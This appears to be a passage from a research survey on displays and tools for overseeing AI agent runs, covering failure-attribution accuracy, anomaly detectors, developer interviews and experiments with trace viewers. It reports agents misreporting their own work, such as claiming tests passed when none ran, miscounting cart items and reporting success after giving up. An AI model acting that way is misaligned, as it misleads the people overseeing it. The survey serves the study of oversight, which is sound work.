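The 91% figure should be reported with its test conditions, because the errors were artificial and the traces had about six steps each, which made the task easier in at least two ways. On natural failures, the same method was right 27% of the time. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a similar figure of 34%, averaged over several kinds of agent. Telling the tool the correct answer to the task helps only a little. In a comparison by Luo and colleagues, it raised the best result on the longer Who&When traces to 36%, using Claude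 Sonnet 5.5. None of these tests used the strongest models available in December 2026, which may do better.

A near miss can also mean little in a short trace. Bakish and colleagues' method came within three steps of the correct step in 84% of the shorter traces, but three steps either side makes a seven-step window, which covers most of a nine-step trace.

The experiments also show that the form of a trace affects how accurately a model reads it. On the shorter traces, Claude Opus 5's accuracy was 46% with the raw log, 49% when the log grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, and 55% with the full graph method. Grouping alone raised the accuracy of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, from 21% to 48%. This is good evidence for giving automated checkers a structured trace, but it doesn't show whether people benefit in the same way.

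### What a red mark means

Suppose a tool marks one step in red in each failed run as the decisive mistake, and is right 24% of the time, as on LongRCA. The mark is a useful place for a developer to start, since a random guess in a 156-step trace would be right less than 1% of the time. But in 76% of runs the mistake is in an unmarked step, so the developer should keep reading if the marked step looks fine.

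The mark is even less useful to an overseer, because these tools assume that the run failed. RecordRoute, for instance, selects the step with the highest score, so it would select one even in a perfect run.

An overseer needs a detector that first judges whether the run failed. Naagarajan and Streif tested one that compares the agent's internal activity with its activity in successful runs. Set to flag 10% of sound runs, it was right about 25% of the runs it flagged if 5% of all runs fail, and about 6% if 1% fail. Those figures imply a hit rate of about 63%, from which the meaning of an unmarked run follows:

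| Faulty runs overall | Faulty among marked runs | Faulty among unmarked runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 25% | 2% |
| 68% | 93% | 46% |

The last row applies the same rates to a much more error-prone workload. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 68% of 2,790 runs by research agents contained at least one error, though not necessarily a wrong final answer. If a detector performed equally well on such runs, nearly half of the unmarked ones would contain an error. An unmarked run is therefore much more likely to contain an error in some workloads than in others, and readers can't tell how likely unless the display includes the failure rate.

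There may also be no single step to mark. Annotators found an average of four errors per trace in *TRAIL*, and 81% of the traces had more than one. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found a step that made success impossible in only 11% of them. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early. Putting one red mark on such a run is an example of Munzner's "wrong abstraction," because the display is designed to show which step broke the run when no step did.

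### Showing where each item came from

Tufte's demand for graphical integrity has to apply to the data as well as the drawing. If the log counted as the data, a bar chart showing three items in the pizza order would have a lie factor of 1, but it would still misrepresent the cart. In Munzner's terms, the designer would have confused "items the agent reported adding" with "items in the cart".

The best defence is to label each item with its source and link it to the underlying event. The pizza display could read "Agent's count: 3. Cart: 2", with a link to the screenshot. A verdict could read "Judged complete by a model that read only the transcript" instead of "Completed". Observed events and generated text should also look different, for example by occupying separate regions. Drawing them alike breaks Munzner's expressiveness principle, because it suggests they are equally well supported.

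Claims about outcomes need a link to the check that established them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any outcome that has no such check in the log, which would expose "all tests pass" when no tests ran. The link must lead to the right kind of check, because a poorly designed program might link the claim to a text search of the test files and make it look better supported than it would with no link.

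Links also help only if people follow them, and the participant with the pizza order already had the browser available. Showing the cart's contents next to the agent's count would probably work better than a link, because the reader would see the mismatch without having to suspect one first.

Most of these defences would not catch the mistake in the payroll run. Its tests did pass, so the claim would carry a valid link to a real event. To expose the mistake, the display would have to show the year of the table the agent found next to the year the user asked for, and someone would have to know in advance that the year was worth checking.

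## What developers say they need and do

A link from an agent's claim to the underlying event helps only if someone follows it. Researchers have mostly learned about developers' habits by asking them. Four teams interviewed people before building tools for inspecting agent runs. Epperson and colleagues did this for AGDebugger, the tool in their study of the two failed Magentic-One runs. In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked people how they had diagnosed recent failures. In *XAgen*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) included two people with limited knowledge of AI. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed regular users of coding agents for a tool called VibeTrace.

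| Interviews for | People | Who they were | Main topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGDebugger (Epperson and colleagues) | 5 | Microsoft staff, two of them core contributors to the framework the tool runs on | Debugging |
| DiLLS (Sheng and colleagues) | 8 | Five PhD students, two product developers and a startup founder | Debugging |
| XAgen (Wang and colleagues) | 12 | Staff of one company: seven developers, two research scientists, a manager and two domain experts | Debugging and improving a system |
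| VibeTrace (Yan and colleagues) | 12 | Eight software engineers, two product managers and two designers | Monitoring, review and intervention |

### Shared complaints

The most common complaint is that logs are too long. The developers who spoke to Epperson and colleagues saved the messages from a task, 50 to 100 or more, to a text file and read them afterwards. All eight people in the DiLLS interviews found it mentally demanding to work out what had happened overall, and three took notes and reorganized the log by hand. Five had trouble deciding where to look first. One interviewee pointed out that a later step may make up for a failed one, so judging a step alone can be misleading.

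People want roughly what Shneiderman's mantra offers, an overview with details on demand. One person in the XAgen interviews wanted to see how work passed between five agents and to click on any agent to see its input and output. But one overview may not be enough, since five of the eight people who spoke to Sheng and colleagues needed different summaries at different times. One sometimes wanted to see how all the plans had changed, and at other times only the operations within one plan.

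Developers also want to know what caused a failure. Yan and colleagues report that existing logs show symptoms, such as a failed command, but not what led to them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs. The original mistake came a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. The figures are rough because a model did the labelling, but they suggest that a developer who starts from the visible failure often has to trace back through much of the run to find the original mistake.

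Developers across the studies also want to intervene at a particular step. According to Epperson and colleagues, agents often carry out the first few steps of a reasonable plan and then get stuck. Developers had to restart the whole run to test a fix, and the error might not happen again. One person in the XAgen interviews sometimes waited ten minutes to check a fix. Several people wanted breakpoints, which pause a run at a chosen step, or a way to return to the last point where the run was going well.

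### Where they differ

Some developers have too little information. One developer in the XAgen interviews had to add print statements because the logs were incomplete. Another couldn't tell whether a problem came from the agent or from the ordinary code around it. This is compatible with complaints that logs are too long, since a log can run to thousands of words and still lack the detail a developer needs.

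Participants disagreed more sharply about summaries. Those in Yan and colleagues' study distrusted the summaries agents wrote of their own work, which often listed actions without evidence, and preferred a record of what the agent had observably done. Those in Sheng and colleagues' study wanted more summarizing, and one XAgen interviewee wanted a system to scan the log, narrow down the problem and suggest fixes. These views are compatible if people distrust an agent's account of its own work more than another model's account of the log, though the other model's account can also be wrong.

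People also differed on what a tool should single out. Some in the XAgen interviews wanted to know which agent was responsible for a success or failure, while those who wanted breakpoints were focused on individual steps. One wanted to know what was taking up the time.

### Four kinds of oversight work

Dhanorkar and colleagues asked a broader question: what do developers do before, during and after an agent's run? Their 17 interviews, from July and August 2025, yielded four kinds of oversight work:

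- **A priori control** means setting limits before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others maintained a file of standing instructions.
- **Co-planning** means agreeing on an approach with the agent. Developers drafted plans with it, split the work into small parts they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves.
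- **Real-time monitoring** means watching the run and stepping in when necessary.
- **Post hoc review** means checking the result, for example by comparing the old and new code, running tests or asking another model.

The first two happen before there is a trace to display, so a waterfall can't improve them directly, though it could show afterwards whether the agent kept to its limits and its plan. Such preparation seems common. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) combined interviews with a survey of software practitioners, and 50.5% of survey respondents set limits in advance, while 30.8% reviewed changes step by step.

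The few developers who noticed trouble during a run relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long running time or too many turns. A timeline would show both. Correcting the agent mid-run often failed. One developer found that the agent rarely got back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. This helps explain why developers want a way to return to an earlier point, since pausing a run is of little use if the agent then continues from a bad state.

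Developers reviewed the agent's code more or less carefully depending on what it was for. One read and approved every line of serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Careful review was slow because the developers hadn't written the code. They also felt they had to reread all of it after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else.

### Rules of thumb

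To save time, many of these developers relied on four rules of thumb. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair given how much code agents produce. But the study did not measure how many errors the rules let through, and each raises concerns.

At least five developers assumed that a good plan meant good work, and treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. But in the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average.

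The second is that code is correct if it passes its tests. Several developers added that this depends on the quality of the tests, and one argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code. The payroll run would pass this check despite its outdated thresholds.

Developers also skimmed function names, lists of changed files or the agent's explanations, assuming this would reveal most problems. One developer checked that the agent's changes matched its stated reasons. This can catch changes that differ from what the agent said it was doing, but not a bad idea carried out as described. Another asked the agent to trace a large code change and diagram its data flow, to check that the main components were connected properly. A connection missing from such a diagram could be an error in either the code or the diagram.

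Finally, developers tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding nothing suspicious. They admitted they were no judge of the language. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. That is reasonable when the agents make different mistakes, but two agents that find the same outdated web page will probably agree on the wrong answer.

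If people look mainly at the plan, the test results and a summary of the changes, they will often miss a warning buried in the trace. It would be better to state what the tests covered right next to "all tests passed".

### Short runs and human checks

In many working systems, people may have only a few steps of agent activity to read at a time. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) drew on 306 survey responses from people who build agents and focused on 86 systems in production or pilot use, across 26 domains including banking, retail and healthcare. In 68% of these systems, the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it ran for fewer than five.

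Ten steps fit on one screen, so most of these systems had little need for collapsed branches or filters, though even ten steps can contain a lot of text. The survey also found that research prototypes ran for more steps than deployed agents, so the complaints about long logs may be more typical of the developers whom tool researchers interview than of teams running agents for customers.

Better displays may still be needed. Pan and colleagues found that teams deliberately kept runs short because they couldn't rely on the agents to work correctly for longer. Some of these teams might allow longer runs if people could oversee them well. The survey dates from 2025, and its respondents came largely from events and online networks for people who build agents. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. The newer figures in *Let the Agent Do It?* cover how practitioners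 oversee agents but not how many steps the agents run, so they don't show whether runs have become longer.

Of the 31 respondents who answered the survey's question about evaluation methods, 74% used human checks and 52% used a language model as a judge. The survey's other headline claim is that 74% of deployed systems depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure doesn't show which one was their main method. The survey's 20 case studies give better support for this claim. Every team there that used a model as a judge also had people review the results. Some sent answers with low confidence scores to experts and checked a random sample of the rest, which should catch some confident mistakes that reviewing only the flagged answers would miss.

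These figures don't measure how well the checks work. Approving every tenth step without reading it counts as human intervention, just as catching a mistake does.

### Engineers who already use waterfalls

Engineers who trace web services have used waterfalls for much longer than agent developers have. Davidson, Wall and Mace (2023), in *A Qualitative Interview Study of Distributed Tracing Visualisation*, interviewed six of these engineers at two large internet companies. They spoke to each engineer twice and watched them use their tools the second time. Watching them work makes the study more informative than its size suggests, because people may forget or leave out steps when they describe their work from memory.

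All six engineers started from measurements of many traces, such as the distribution of response times, and in many investigations they never opened an individual trace. When they did open one, they usually had a hypothesis and wanted to search for something specific, and some resorted to the browser's text search. In effect, they followed Shneiderman's order for the whole collection and van Ham and Perer's order within a trace.

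The developers also needed to know what a normal trace looked like. All of them compared traces, mostly by opening several browser windows side by side. Davidson and colleagues recommend showing typical values inside each trace. As an alternative to "overview first", they also suggest a simple starting view that users can expand. This view would suit beginners, who felt overwhelmed, but experts already complained that useful details were several clicks away. Letting users save their own views would help with this.

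The tracing engineers' needs overlap with those of agent developers, but the two groups do different jobs. The engineers mostly wanted to find out which service had failed so that they could contact the team responsible, and they seldom used traces to find the error in the code. An agent developer who has identified the web surfer as the source of a mistake still has to read what it did. A waterfall that works well for locating a failure may therefore be inadequate for understanding it.

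The waterfall's popularity is not good evidence that it works. Davidson and colleagues examined 14 tracing tools, all of which used a waterfall, but the researchers knew of no rigorous justification for the design. Developers of in-house tools received little feedback from users, and one wanted to retire a view that another interviewee mainly relied on.

### Which level interviews can test

Interviews are a good way to test whether the intended users have the problem that a display is meant to solve, which is the top level of Munzner's nested model. For debugging, the evidence that they do is fairly strong. People in different jobs and companies describe the same trouble with long logs, and their accounts are consistent with the time researchers spent labelling failures by hand.

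At the second level, data and task abstraction, interviews can only suggest what to try. Someone who asks for causes might be helped more by a dependency graph or by two related messages placed side by side. Researchers have to watch people use each display for their own work to learn which helps more. Interviews are even less useful at the third level, where the question is whether people read a particular drawing quickly and correctly.

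Oversight is harder to study by asking developers what they need, because they can describe only the problems they noticed. A developer who approved a faulty run and never found out cannot say what the display should have shown. Three of the four tool teams asked mainly about debugging, where people already knew something had failed. Most of the resulting requests were for ways to save effort, and a tool could meet all of them without reducing the number of errors people miss.

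The samples also limit how much the agreement means. The four tool studies interviewed 37 people in total, and two of the teams recruited within their own companies. Four of the six tracing engineers built or maintained tracing tools. In the VibeTrace study, the needs identified in the interviews (to observe, understand, intervene and reuse corrections) match the tool's features almost exactly. The interviews may have shaped the design, which was their purpose, or the designers may have listened most closely to requests for what they already hoped to build. This doubt applies less to the finding that developers rarely watch their agents live, because Dhanorkar and colleagues weren't designing a tool.

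## Experiments on earlier software, control-room and machine-learning displays

Researchers need experiments to show that a display makes people more accurate, while interviews can show that developers want a better one. Researchers ran such experiments on ordinary programs, simulated industrial plants and machine-learning models well before anyone built displays for agents. Many of the displays helped, but in most cases the participants had a specific question to answer, as in debugging, and could find the answer in the recorded data.

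### Understanding a program from its trace

Cornelissen, Zaidman and van Deursen, in *A Controlled Experiment for Program Comprehension through Trace Visualization*, reviewed 21 trace display techniques for programmers published between 1988 and 2008 and found no controlled experiment on any of them. They then tested their own tool, Extravis, which has two linked views. One places the program's classes (the units that make up a Java program) around a circle and draws the calls between them as lines across the middle. The other compresses all the calls in a run into one tall timeline.

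The 34 participants were mostly PhD and master's students, with six from industry. They answered questions about Checkstyle, a 57,000-line program that checks whether source code follows a style guide. Half used Eclipse, a standard programming environment, and the other half used Eclipse with Extravis, which held traces of two runs with 31,260 and 17,126 calls. Over the six questions in the main analysis, the Extravis group took 22% less time on average (60 minutes instead of 77) and scored 43% higher (17.9 points out of 24 instead of 12.5).

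The average scores for each question, out of 4, show where the gain came from:

| Question | Eclipse | Eclipse and Extravis |
|---|---|---|
| Name the main stages of a run | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Find classes that many others call but that call almost none | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Find a class that would fit better in another package | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Describe the life cycle of one style check | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| List the calls between two named classes | 1.6 | 3.5 |
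| Find the extra calls involved in a different check | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Explain how a warning reaches the user (not in the main analysis) | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Say whether a check reports a warning on a given file (not in the main analysis) | 2.6 | 3.2 |

Three questions about which classes call which account for 4.6 points of the 5.5-point difference between the groups. Eclipse users had to open one source file after another to work this out, whereas Extravis users could select two classes and see the calls between them. The display made little difference on the broader questions.

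On the warning question, the Extravis group was slower and less accurate. Cornelissen and colleagues think this was because the question gave no clear starting point, so people did not know what to look for in the trace. The researchers left the last two questions out of the main analysis because several participants had run out of time by then. Including the average scores for those questions would reduce the Extravis group's overall advantage from 43% to roughly 32%. An overseer is in much the same position as a reader with a trace and no starting point, so it is a pity that only one question tested this.

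The Eclipse group also had no traces, so some of the benefit may have come from having the trace data rather than from how Extravis displayed it. Experiments that compare a display with the raw log avoid this problem.

### A map against a timeline

ExplorViz draws a program as a city, with packages as districts, classes as buildings and calls as lines, which are thicker for more calls. Districts can stay closed until the user opens them, an idea its designers took from Shneiderman's mantra. Fittkau, Finke and colleagues (2015) compared ExplorViz with Extravis in two experiments, reported in *Comparing Trace Visualizations for Program Comprehension through Controlled Experiments*. The first used a large program called PMD, and the second used Babsi, a small app that undergraduates had written for pharmacists.

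| | PMD | Babsi |
|---|---|---|
| Classes and calls in the trace | 279 and 421,239 | 42 and 388 |
| Students in the analysis | 24 | 47 |
| Average time: Extravis | 48 min | 32 min |
| Average time: ExplorViz | 34 min | 29 min |
| Average score: Extravis | 8.4 of 18 | 9.4 of 22 |
| Average score: ExplorViz | 13.6 of 18 | 13.0 of 22 |

ExplorViz users scored 61% higher on the large program and 39% higher on the small one, but were significantly faster only on the large one. The speed advantage therefore seems to depend on program size, though the two programs also differed in design quality and the students differed in experience.

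The researchers had switched off ExplorViz's trace replay, so its users could see the calls but not step through them in order. They still did better, because most of the questions were about which parts communicate. The result supports using a map for such questions, but it provides little evidence about questions of order, which a map can't answer. The researchers had also built ExplorViz, although the graders did not know which tool each student had used.

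Screen recordings of the sessions revealed how Extravis users went wrong. Some missed a call because it appeared only once and the timeline drew it as a thin line. Others mixed up the colours for incoming and outgoing calls. Some skipped whole stretches of the trace, since nothing on the screen marked the parts they had already viewed. Two students never pressed "Show full trace" and so studied 0.02% of it. (They scored so low that the researchers excluded them.)

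All these mistakes could happen with an agent viewer. An unauthorized email may also be one thin line among thousands, and a viewer that loads only the first 1,000 spans may look complete. Two easy precautions would be to mark the steps that a reader has not opened and to print "1,000 of 2,000 spans" at the top. They matter most for oversight, where nothing else would prompt the reader to keep looking.

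### A diagram against the raw log

When computers work together by exchanging messages, sorting their log entries by time can mislead readers, because one event may appear before another even though neither could have influenced the other. ShiViz, a tool for such systems, draws each computer as a vertical line and each message as a diagonal line between two of them. An earlier event could have affected a later one only if a path along these lines leads from the first to the second.

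In *Visualizing distributed system executions*, Beschastnikh, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested ShiViz against raw logs, the usual comparison in experiments on agents too. Fifteen people had only the logs, and 24 had the logs and ShiViz. They had an hour to answer 15 questions. Some of the results were:

| Task | Correct with raw logs | Correct with ShiViz |
|---|---|---|
| Find which computers logged a given event | 87% | 63% |
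| Follow the exchanges between two particular computers | 47% | 79% |
| Find requests and their responses (two questions) | 33% and 20% | 96% and 75% |
| Identify a computer that behaved like another (average of two questions) | 7% | 61% |
| Explain why two runs diverged | 7% | 13% |

The raw log did better on questions that a text search could answer. ShiViz did much better on questions about patterns spread over many entries, which readers of a log have to assemble in their heads. The differences were statistically significant on six of the 15 questions, all in favour of ShiViz.

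The last row is the most relevant to agent failures. Most ShiViz users put the two runs side by side and looked for the first point where they differed. Their answers showed that they had seen the communication diverge, but nearly all of them failed to explain that the cause was an extra client request in one run. The display helped them find the difference but not understand it, and a developer who finds the first wrong step in an agent's run could easily have the same problem.

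Beschastnikh and colleagues also followed two experienced researchers who used ShiViz in their own work. One had spent several weeks investigating a puzzling delay with tools that mostly reported averages. With ShiViz, she found within hours that some threads (parts of a program that run in parallel) took too long to wake up when their turn came. This is one person's account, but it is a good example of how a display of individual events can reveal a fault that averages hide. The full log had about 70 million events, too many for ShiViz to display, so she looked at around 4,000. She could choose those only because she already had a precise question.

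In a university course, 70 students used ShiViz on programs in which a group of computers must elect a leader. One team noticed in the diagram that two computers often listed themselves as leader at the same time. The assignment had not told the team to look for that fault, so the case is closer to oversight than the experiment was. The team could recognize the fault because they knew a simple rule that every correct program obeys.

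### What changed since it last worked

Developers often compare a slow or failed run with a good one. Sambasivan, Shafer and colleagues (2013), in *Visualizing Request-Flow Comparison to Aid Performance Diagnosis in Distributed Systems*, tested three ways of showing such a comparison with 26 people, some of whom developed distributed systems professionally. The first put the two flows of requests side by side, the second marked the differences in a single diagram, and the third animated the change from one to the other. None was best overall, and the benefits of each depended on the type of problem and how people used the display. The related dissertation, *Diagnosing performance changes in distributed systems by comparing request flows* (2013), reports that the comparisons helped developers quickly find a starting point for diagnosis.

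If developers compare agent runs side by side, the display should mark the differences. Two user studies in *The Effect of Animation, Dual View, Difference Layers and Relative ReLayout* found that placing two diagrams side by side worked poorly on its own, but participants liked the arrangement when an added layer showed what had changed. Marking the differences and animating them each helped, and participants preferred having both. Marking differences would probably also help in small multiples of agent runs, for example by outlining any step that appears in fewer than a tenth of the runs.

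Anand, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Multi-Dimensional Distributed Trace Comparison with Contrast*, draw one trace over the typical pattern of a large collection. Comparing a run with only one other can mislead, since any two runs differ somewhat. To test the system, they slowed down one service, made another fail, added retries and cut some network connections. Each fault showed up in the display or in a report that a language model wrote from the same data.

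The researchers examined the results themselves and knew which faults they had introduced, so their test shows that the evidence was visible, but not that an engineer would have noticed it. The faults also changed timing, structure or error messages, and none made a service promptly return the wrong answer.

One of their case studies shows how summary figures can mislead a supervisor. In a simulated social network, healthy requests took a median of 314 milliseconds. During a network failure the median fell to 54, because many requests failed almost at once. The slowest 1% took at least 1,043 milliseconds, up from at least 659. A supervisor who watched only the median would have seen a marked improvement. An agent that gives up early and reports success would lower the average running time in the same way.

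### From software traces to agent traces

Of the results on earlier systems, the findings about structure and delay carry over best to agents. An agent's trace records which tool the agent called and how long the call took as reliably as a program's trace records that one class called another. A diagram should therefore help someone who wants to know which agents exchanged messages, or whether anything called the test runner, roughly as much as it helped the ShiViz users. The evidence extends to some kinds of error. In *HookLens*, 12 web developers detected known bad patterns in a program more accurately with a picture of the dependencies between its components than with ordinary code editors. The picture can show those faults because they lie in the program's structure. An agent system in which two agents keep handing a task back to each other has a similar fault.

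Comparing runs works less well for agents than for most software, which behaves in nearly the same way each time. If Checkstyle checks the same file twice, it should make the same calls, so a new call means that something has changed. Distributed systems vary more because messages can arrive in a different order. Agents vary more still, so a comparison will turn up many differences unrelated to a failure. The remedy is to compare with a large set of runs, as Anand and colleagues do. This still identifies only unusual runs, and the payroll agent's search for tax thresholds would look normal.

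The experiments on traces also depended on questions with definite answers. A participant who listed the calls between two classes was either right or wrong, and could check by looking again. Someone reading an agent's trace can seldom tell whether a plausible step was right.

### Control rooms

People who run power stations and chemical plants do work much closer to monitoring AI agents. They watch for long periods in which nothing is wrong, and the most dangerous faults are those that nobody predicted. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design for them around 1990. An ecological display adds the plant's goals, and the physical laws that connect the sensor readings, to the equipment and readings shown on a conventional control-room display.

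A water tank shows the difference between conventional and ecological displays. If 10 litres a second flow in and 7 flow out, the water in the tank should increase by 3 litres a second. A conventional display gives the inflow, outflow and level as separate readings, and the operator has to do the arithmetic. An ecological display might draw the inflow and outflow as bars on a common scale and join their ends with a line whose slope shows whether the level should be rising. If the slope indicates that the level should rise but it stays flat, water is escaping or a sensor is wrong. The operator can see that there is a problem without having anticipated either cause.

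Much of the experimental work used a simulated plant with two heated reservoirs, which participants had to keep at set temperatures while meeting a demand for water. *Inducing Effective Operator Control Through Ecological Interface Design* (Pawlak and Vicente, 1996) compared a display of the equipment with an ecological display that also showed the balances of mass and energy. The two groups performed about equally well in normal operation, but people with the ecological display detected faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately. The ecological display showed the current state well but gave too little of the history leading up to it.

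Professional nuclear plant operators showed a similar pattern. *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control* (Burns, Skraaning and colleagues, 2008) used a full-scale plant simulator to compare ecological displays with traditional ones and with modern displays designed around the operators' tasks. The ecological displays had their clearest advantage in operators' awareness of what was happening during events the plant was not designed to withstand. Operators have procedures and practice for routine work, which leaves much less room for improvement, so a test of routine work alone could have made the displays seem useless.

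These results are among the most encouraging for oversight because the displays improved detection as well as speed. But they depend on the fact that mass and energy balance in every working plant, so any leak upsets the balance, even one nobody anticipated. Agents have no comparable law connecting a user's request with a correct answer.

Some tasks have partial substitutes. If an agent moves 500 files, the destination should hold 500 more files than before. If it reconciles a company's accounts, debits should equal credits. A display that showed such totals side by side throughout the run could reveal errors its designer had not foreseen, and would be worth testing. It would not have revealed the error in the payroll run, because the 2025 thresholds are as consistent with one another as the 2026 ones.

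The totals also need an independent source. In *Minimal Instrumentation May Compromise Failure Diagnosis With an Ecological Interface* (2004), Reising and Sanderson found that the benefit of an ecological display depended on the plant having enough sensors. With too few, the display has to calculate some values from others, and the calculation can hide a fault. This problem is extreme in a display that compares the 500 files requested with the agent's own report of "500 files moved". It will show matching totals even if the destination folder is empty.

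### Charts that explain a model

Data scientists use charts to examine how a machine-learning model makes its predictions. One common chart shows how the prediction changes with a single input, such as a person's age. Another shows how much each input raised or lowered a single prediction. Both are meant partly to expose mistakes in the model or its data, a purpose close to that of an agent display.

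In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested how well data scientists understood and used charts meant to explain machine-learning models. They watched 11 data scientists explore a model that predicted people's incomes, after planting several common problems in its data. For example, they had replaced some ages with the average, 38, which produced a spike in the chart at that age. They then surveyed 197 data scientists about similar charts. Many participants trusted the charts too much or used them for unsuitable purposes, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

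The spike is the most instructive case because the chart made the fault visible and at least one participant saw it. That person could not say why 38 should matter so much, but accepted it because the chart showed it clearly. The study had no group without charts, so it cannot establish that the charts made anyone worse at finding the problems. It does show that people can notice an oddity without recognizing it as an error, even when they are trained in data science.

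This warning applies to agents with little change. Agent traces may be harder to judge than a visibly strange spike at age 38, because the agent usually supplies a fluent reason for each step and the reader does not have to invent one.

The successes of earlier displays therefore carry over least well to judging whether a plausible step was right. Extravis users could confirm a call by finding it in the trace, and plant operators could check a reading against the laws of physics. Someone reading the trace of the payroll run can't check the thresholds in either way.

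## Experiments with developers diagnosing agent failures

Several teams have tested displays of AI agents' runs with developers and computer science students. The displays usually worked better than a raw log, sometimes by a wide margin. But most participants knew before opening a run that it had failed, so these experiments are mainly about debugging.

### DiLLS: a summary in three layers

DiLLS, the tool by Sheng and colleagues, divides a run into an activity, actions and operations. The scheme comes from activity theory, which uses it to describe human work. For example, organizing a volunteer event is an activity, coordinating the volunteers is an action, and sending one of them an email is an operation.

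For an agent system, the activity is the whole attempt to answer the user's request. DiLLS shows it as a table with a row for each planned action. Each row shows the action's status (completed, failed or not started), the agents that worked on it, and markers for stretches with and without progress. A warning icon appears wherever the orchestrator replaced its plan, and hovering over the icon shows the system's explanation of what went wrong. Clicking a progress marker opens a list of operations with a short summary of each, and clicking an operation opens its log entry.

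This follows Shneiderman's mantra closely, but a language model generates the statuses, progress judgements and summaries in the top two layers.

Twelve developers each diagnosed two Magentic-One runs that had ended in wrong answers, one with DiLLS and one with the log in time order. They had 20 minutes per run. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log, and rated their confidence at 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS and 3.42 with the log. Three developers studied each run in each condition. All three reported the same failure in 58% of cases with DiLLS and 20% with the log.

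The advantage was clearest for unworkable plans and skipped actions. To find a skipped action in a log, a reader has to compare the plan with steps that may be hundreds of lines further down, and one participant complained of constant scrolling. DiLLS puts the plan and its execution in the same table, which plausibly helped.

The experiment's main weakness is that nobody determined which of the reported failures were real, although participants had to give evidence for each one. Someone who reports more failures may be better at spotting them or quicker to call something a failure. In total, the 12 participants reported about 44 failures with DiLLS and 27 with the log. The published averages don't rule out, for example, that 55% of the DiLLS reports and 70% of the log reports were correct. In that case, participants would have found more real failures with DiLLS (24 instead of 19) but also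 raised more false alarms (20 instead of 8).

The higher agreement doesn't prove that DiLLS helped people diagnose failures correctly. All three people who studied a run with DiLLS saw the same generated labels, so a wrong "failed" label could have led them to the same wrong conclusion. Sheng and colleagues also seem to have measured agreement on types of failure, so two people who pointed to different planning mistakes may have counted as agreeing.

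One participant did check the details behind the labels. The system had recorded progress under a revised plan, although the agents had only found the same article as before and again failed to get the information from it. She concluded that the agents had judged their progress without considering what earlier plans had achieved. The wrong label helped her find this problem because she questioned it, but a reader in a hurry might have accepted it.

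### VibeTrace: questions with right answers

VibeTrace draws a coding agent's run as a graph that leads from the user's request to the outcome. Each node is an action. Its icon shows the type of action, its size shows the duration, and its opacity shows the number of tokens used. Failed actions are red. The user can return to an earlier node and give a new instruction, which starts a new branch and leaves the old one visible for comparison.

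The test by Yan and colleagues has the clearest result in this group because every question had a right answer. They took ten extracts from real coding sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question about each, on what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Twenty people answered five questions with VibeTrace and five with the ordinary terminal output of OpenCode, the coding agent that VibeTrace is built on. With VibeTrace, they answered 95% of the questions correctly and took an average of 44.0 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 99.7 seconds with the terminal output.

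This is good evidence that a display can make people more accurate as well as faster. However, people answering a multiple-choice question know what to look for and have only a few possible answers to check, and people who are asked what caused an error already know that there was one. An overseer has none of this help. The short answer times also suggest that the questions were much easier than a real diagnosis, which can take ten minutes of reading before a developer tries anything.

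A case from a separate trial with eight experienced users is closer to ordinary work. One of them asked an agent to compare two interface techniques and present the results as a web page. The graph split into two branches, and the second contained three red nodes. The first marked a rate limit on a web search, which was harmless because later searches worked. The other two marked an overlong command and an invalid tool call, both because the agent had no tool for writing files. The user opened the red nodes one by one, then found the cause in the agent's closing summary.

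The graph could mark all three faults because they had returned errors. In the payroll run, where the agent used the wrong year's tax thresholds, no node would be red. VibeTrace sizes nodes by duration, so the 0.3-second search that caused the mistake would also be the smallest node.

### AgentStepper: what actually changed

Programmers use debuggers to set breakpoints and run a program one step at a time. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) adapts the idea to coding agents. The tool shows a run as two conversations in adjacent columns, one between the agent's program and the language model and the other between the program and its tools. A model condenses each message into one sentence, and the developer can click to see the full text. The tool also saves the state of the files after every tool call, so the developer can see what each call changed. The developer can pause a running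 agent and edit a prompt or a tool's output before letting it continue.

Twelve students and PhD candidates took part in the experiment. Six used AgentStepper, and six read the log files in a code editor. All twelve worked on finished runs, so the experiment didn't test breakpoints or stepping.

In the first task, participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which an agent kept repeating the same edit. The median score was 67% with AgentStepper and 64% with the logs, though the paper's abstract describes these figures as means. In the other two tasks, participants had 12 minutes to find a bug in the agent's program that had made a run fail. AgentStepper users found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts and log readers in 2 of 12. Hutter and Pradel excluded one AgentStepper user's attempts because that person had worked with these agents before.

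The first bug helps explain why AgentStepper made more difference here. An agent tried to repair some code, and the tool call reported success, but the change never reached the files. AgentStepper's record of the files exposed the mismatch. This is good evidence for showing observed events next to reported ones, but weaker evidence for the two-column layout, because the log readers had no comparable record of the files and might have done much better with one.

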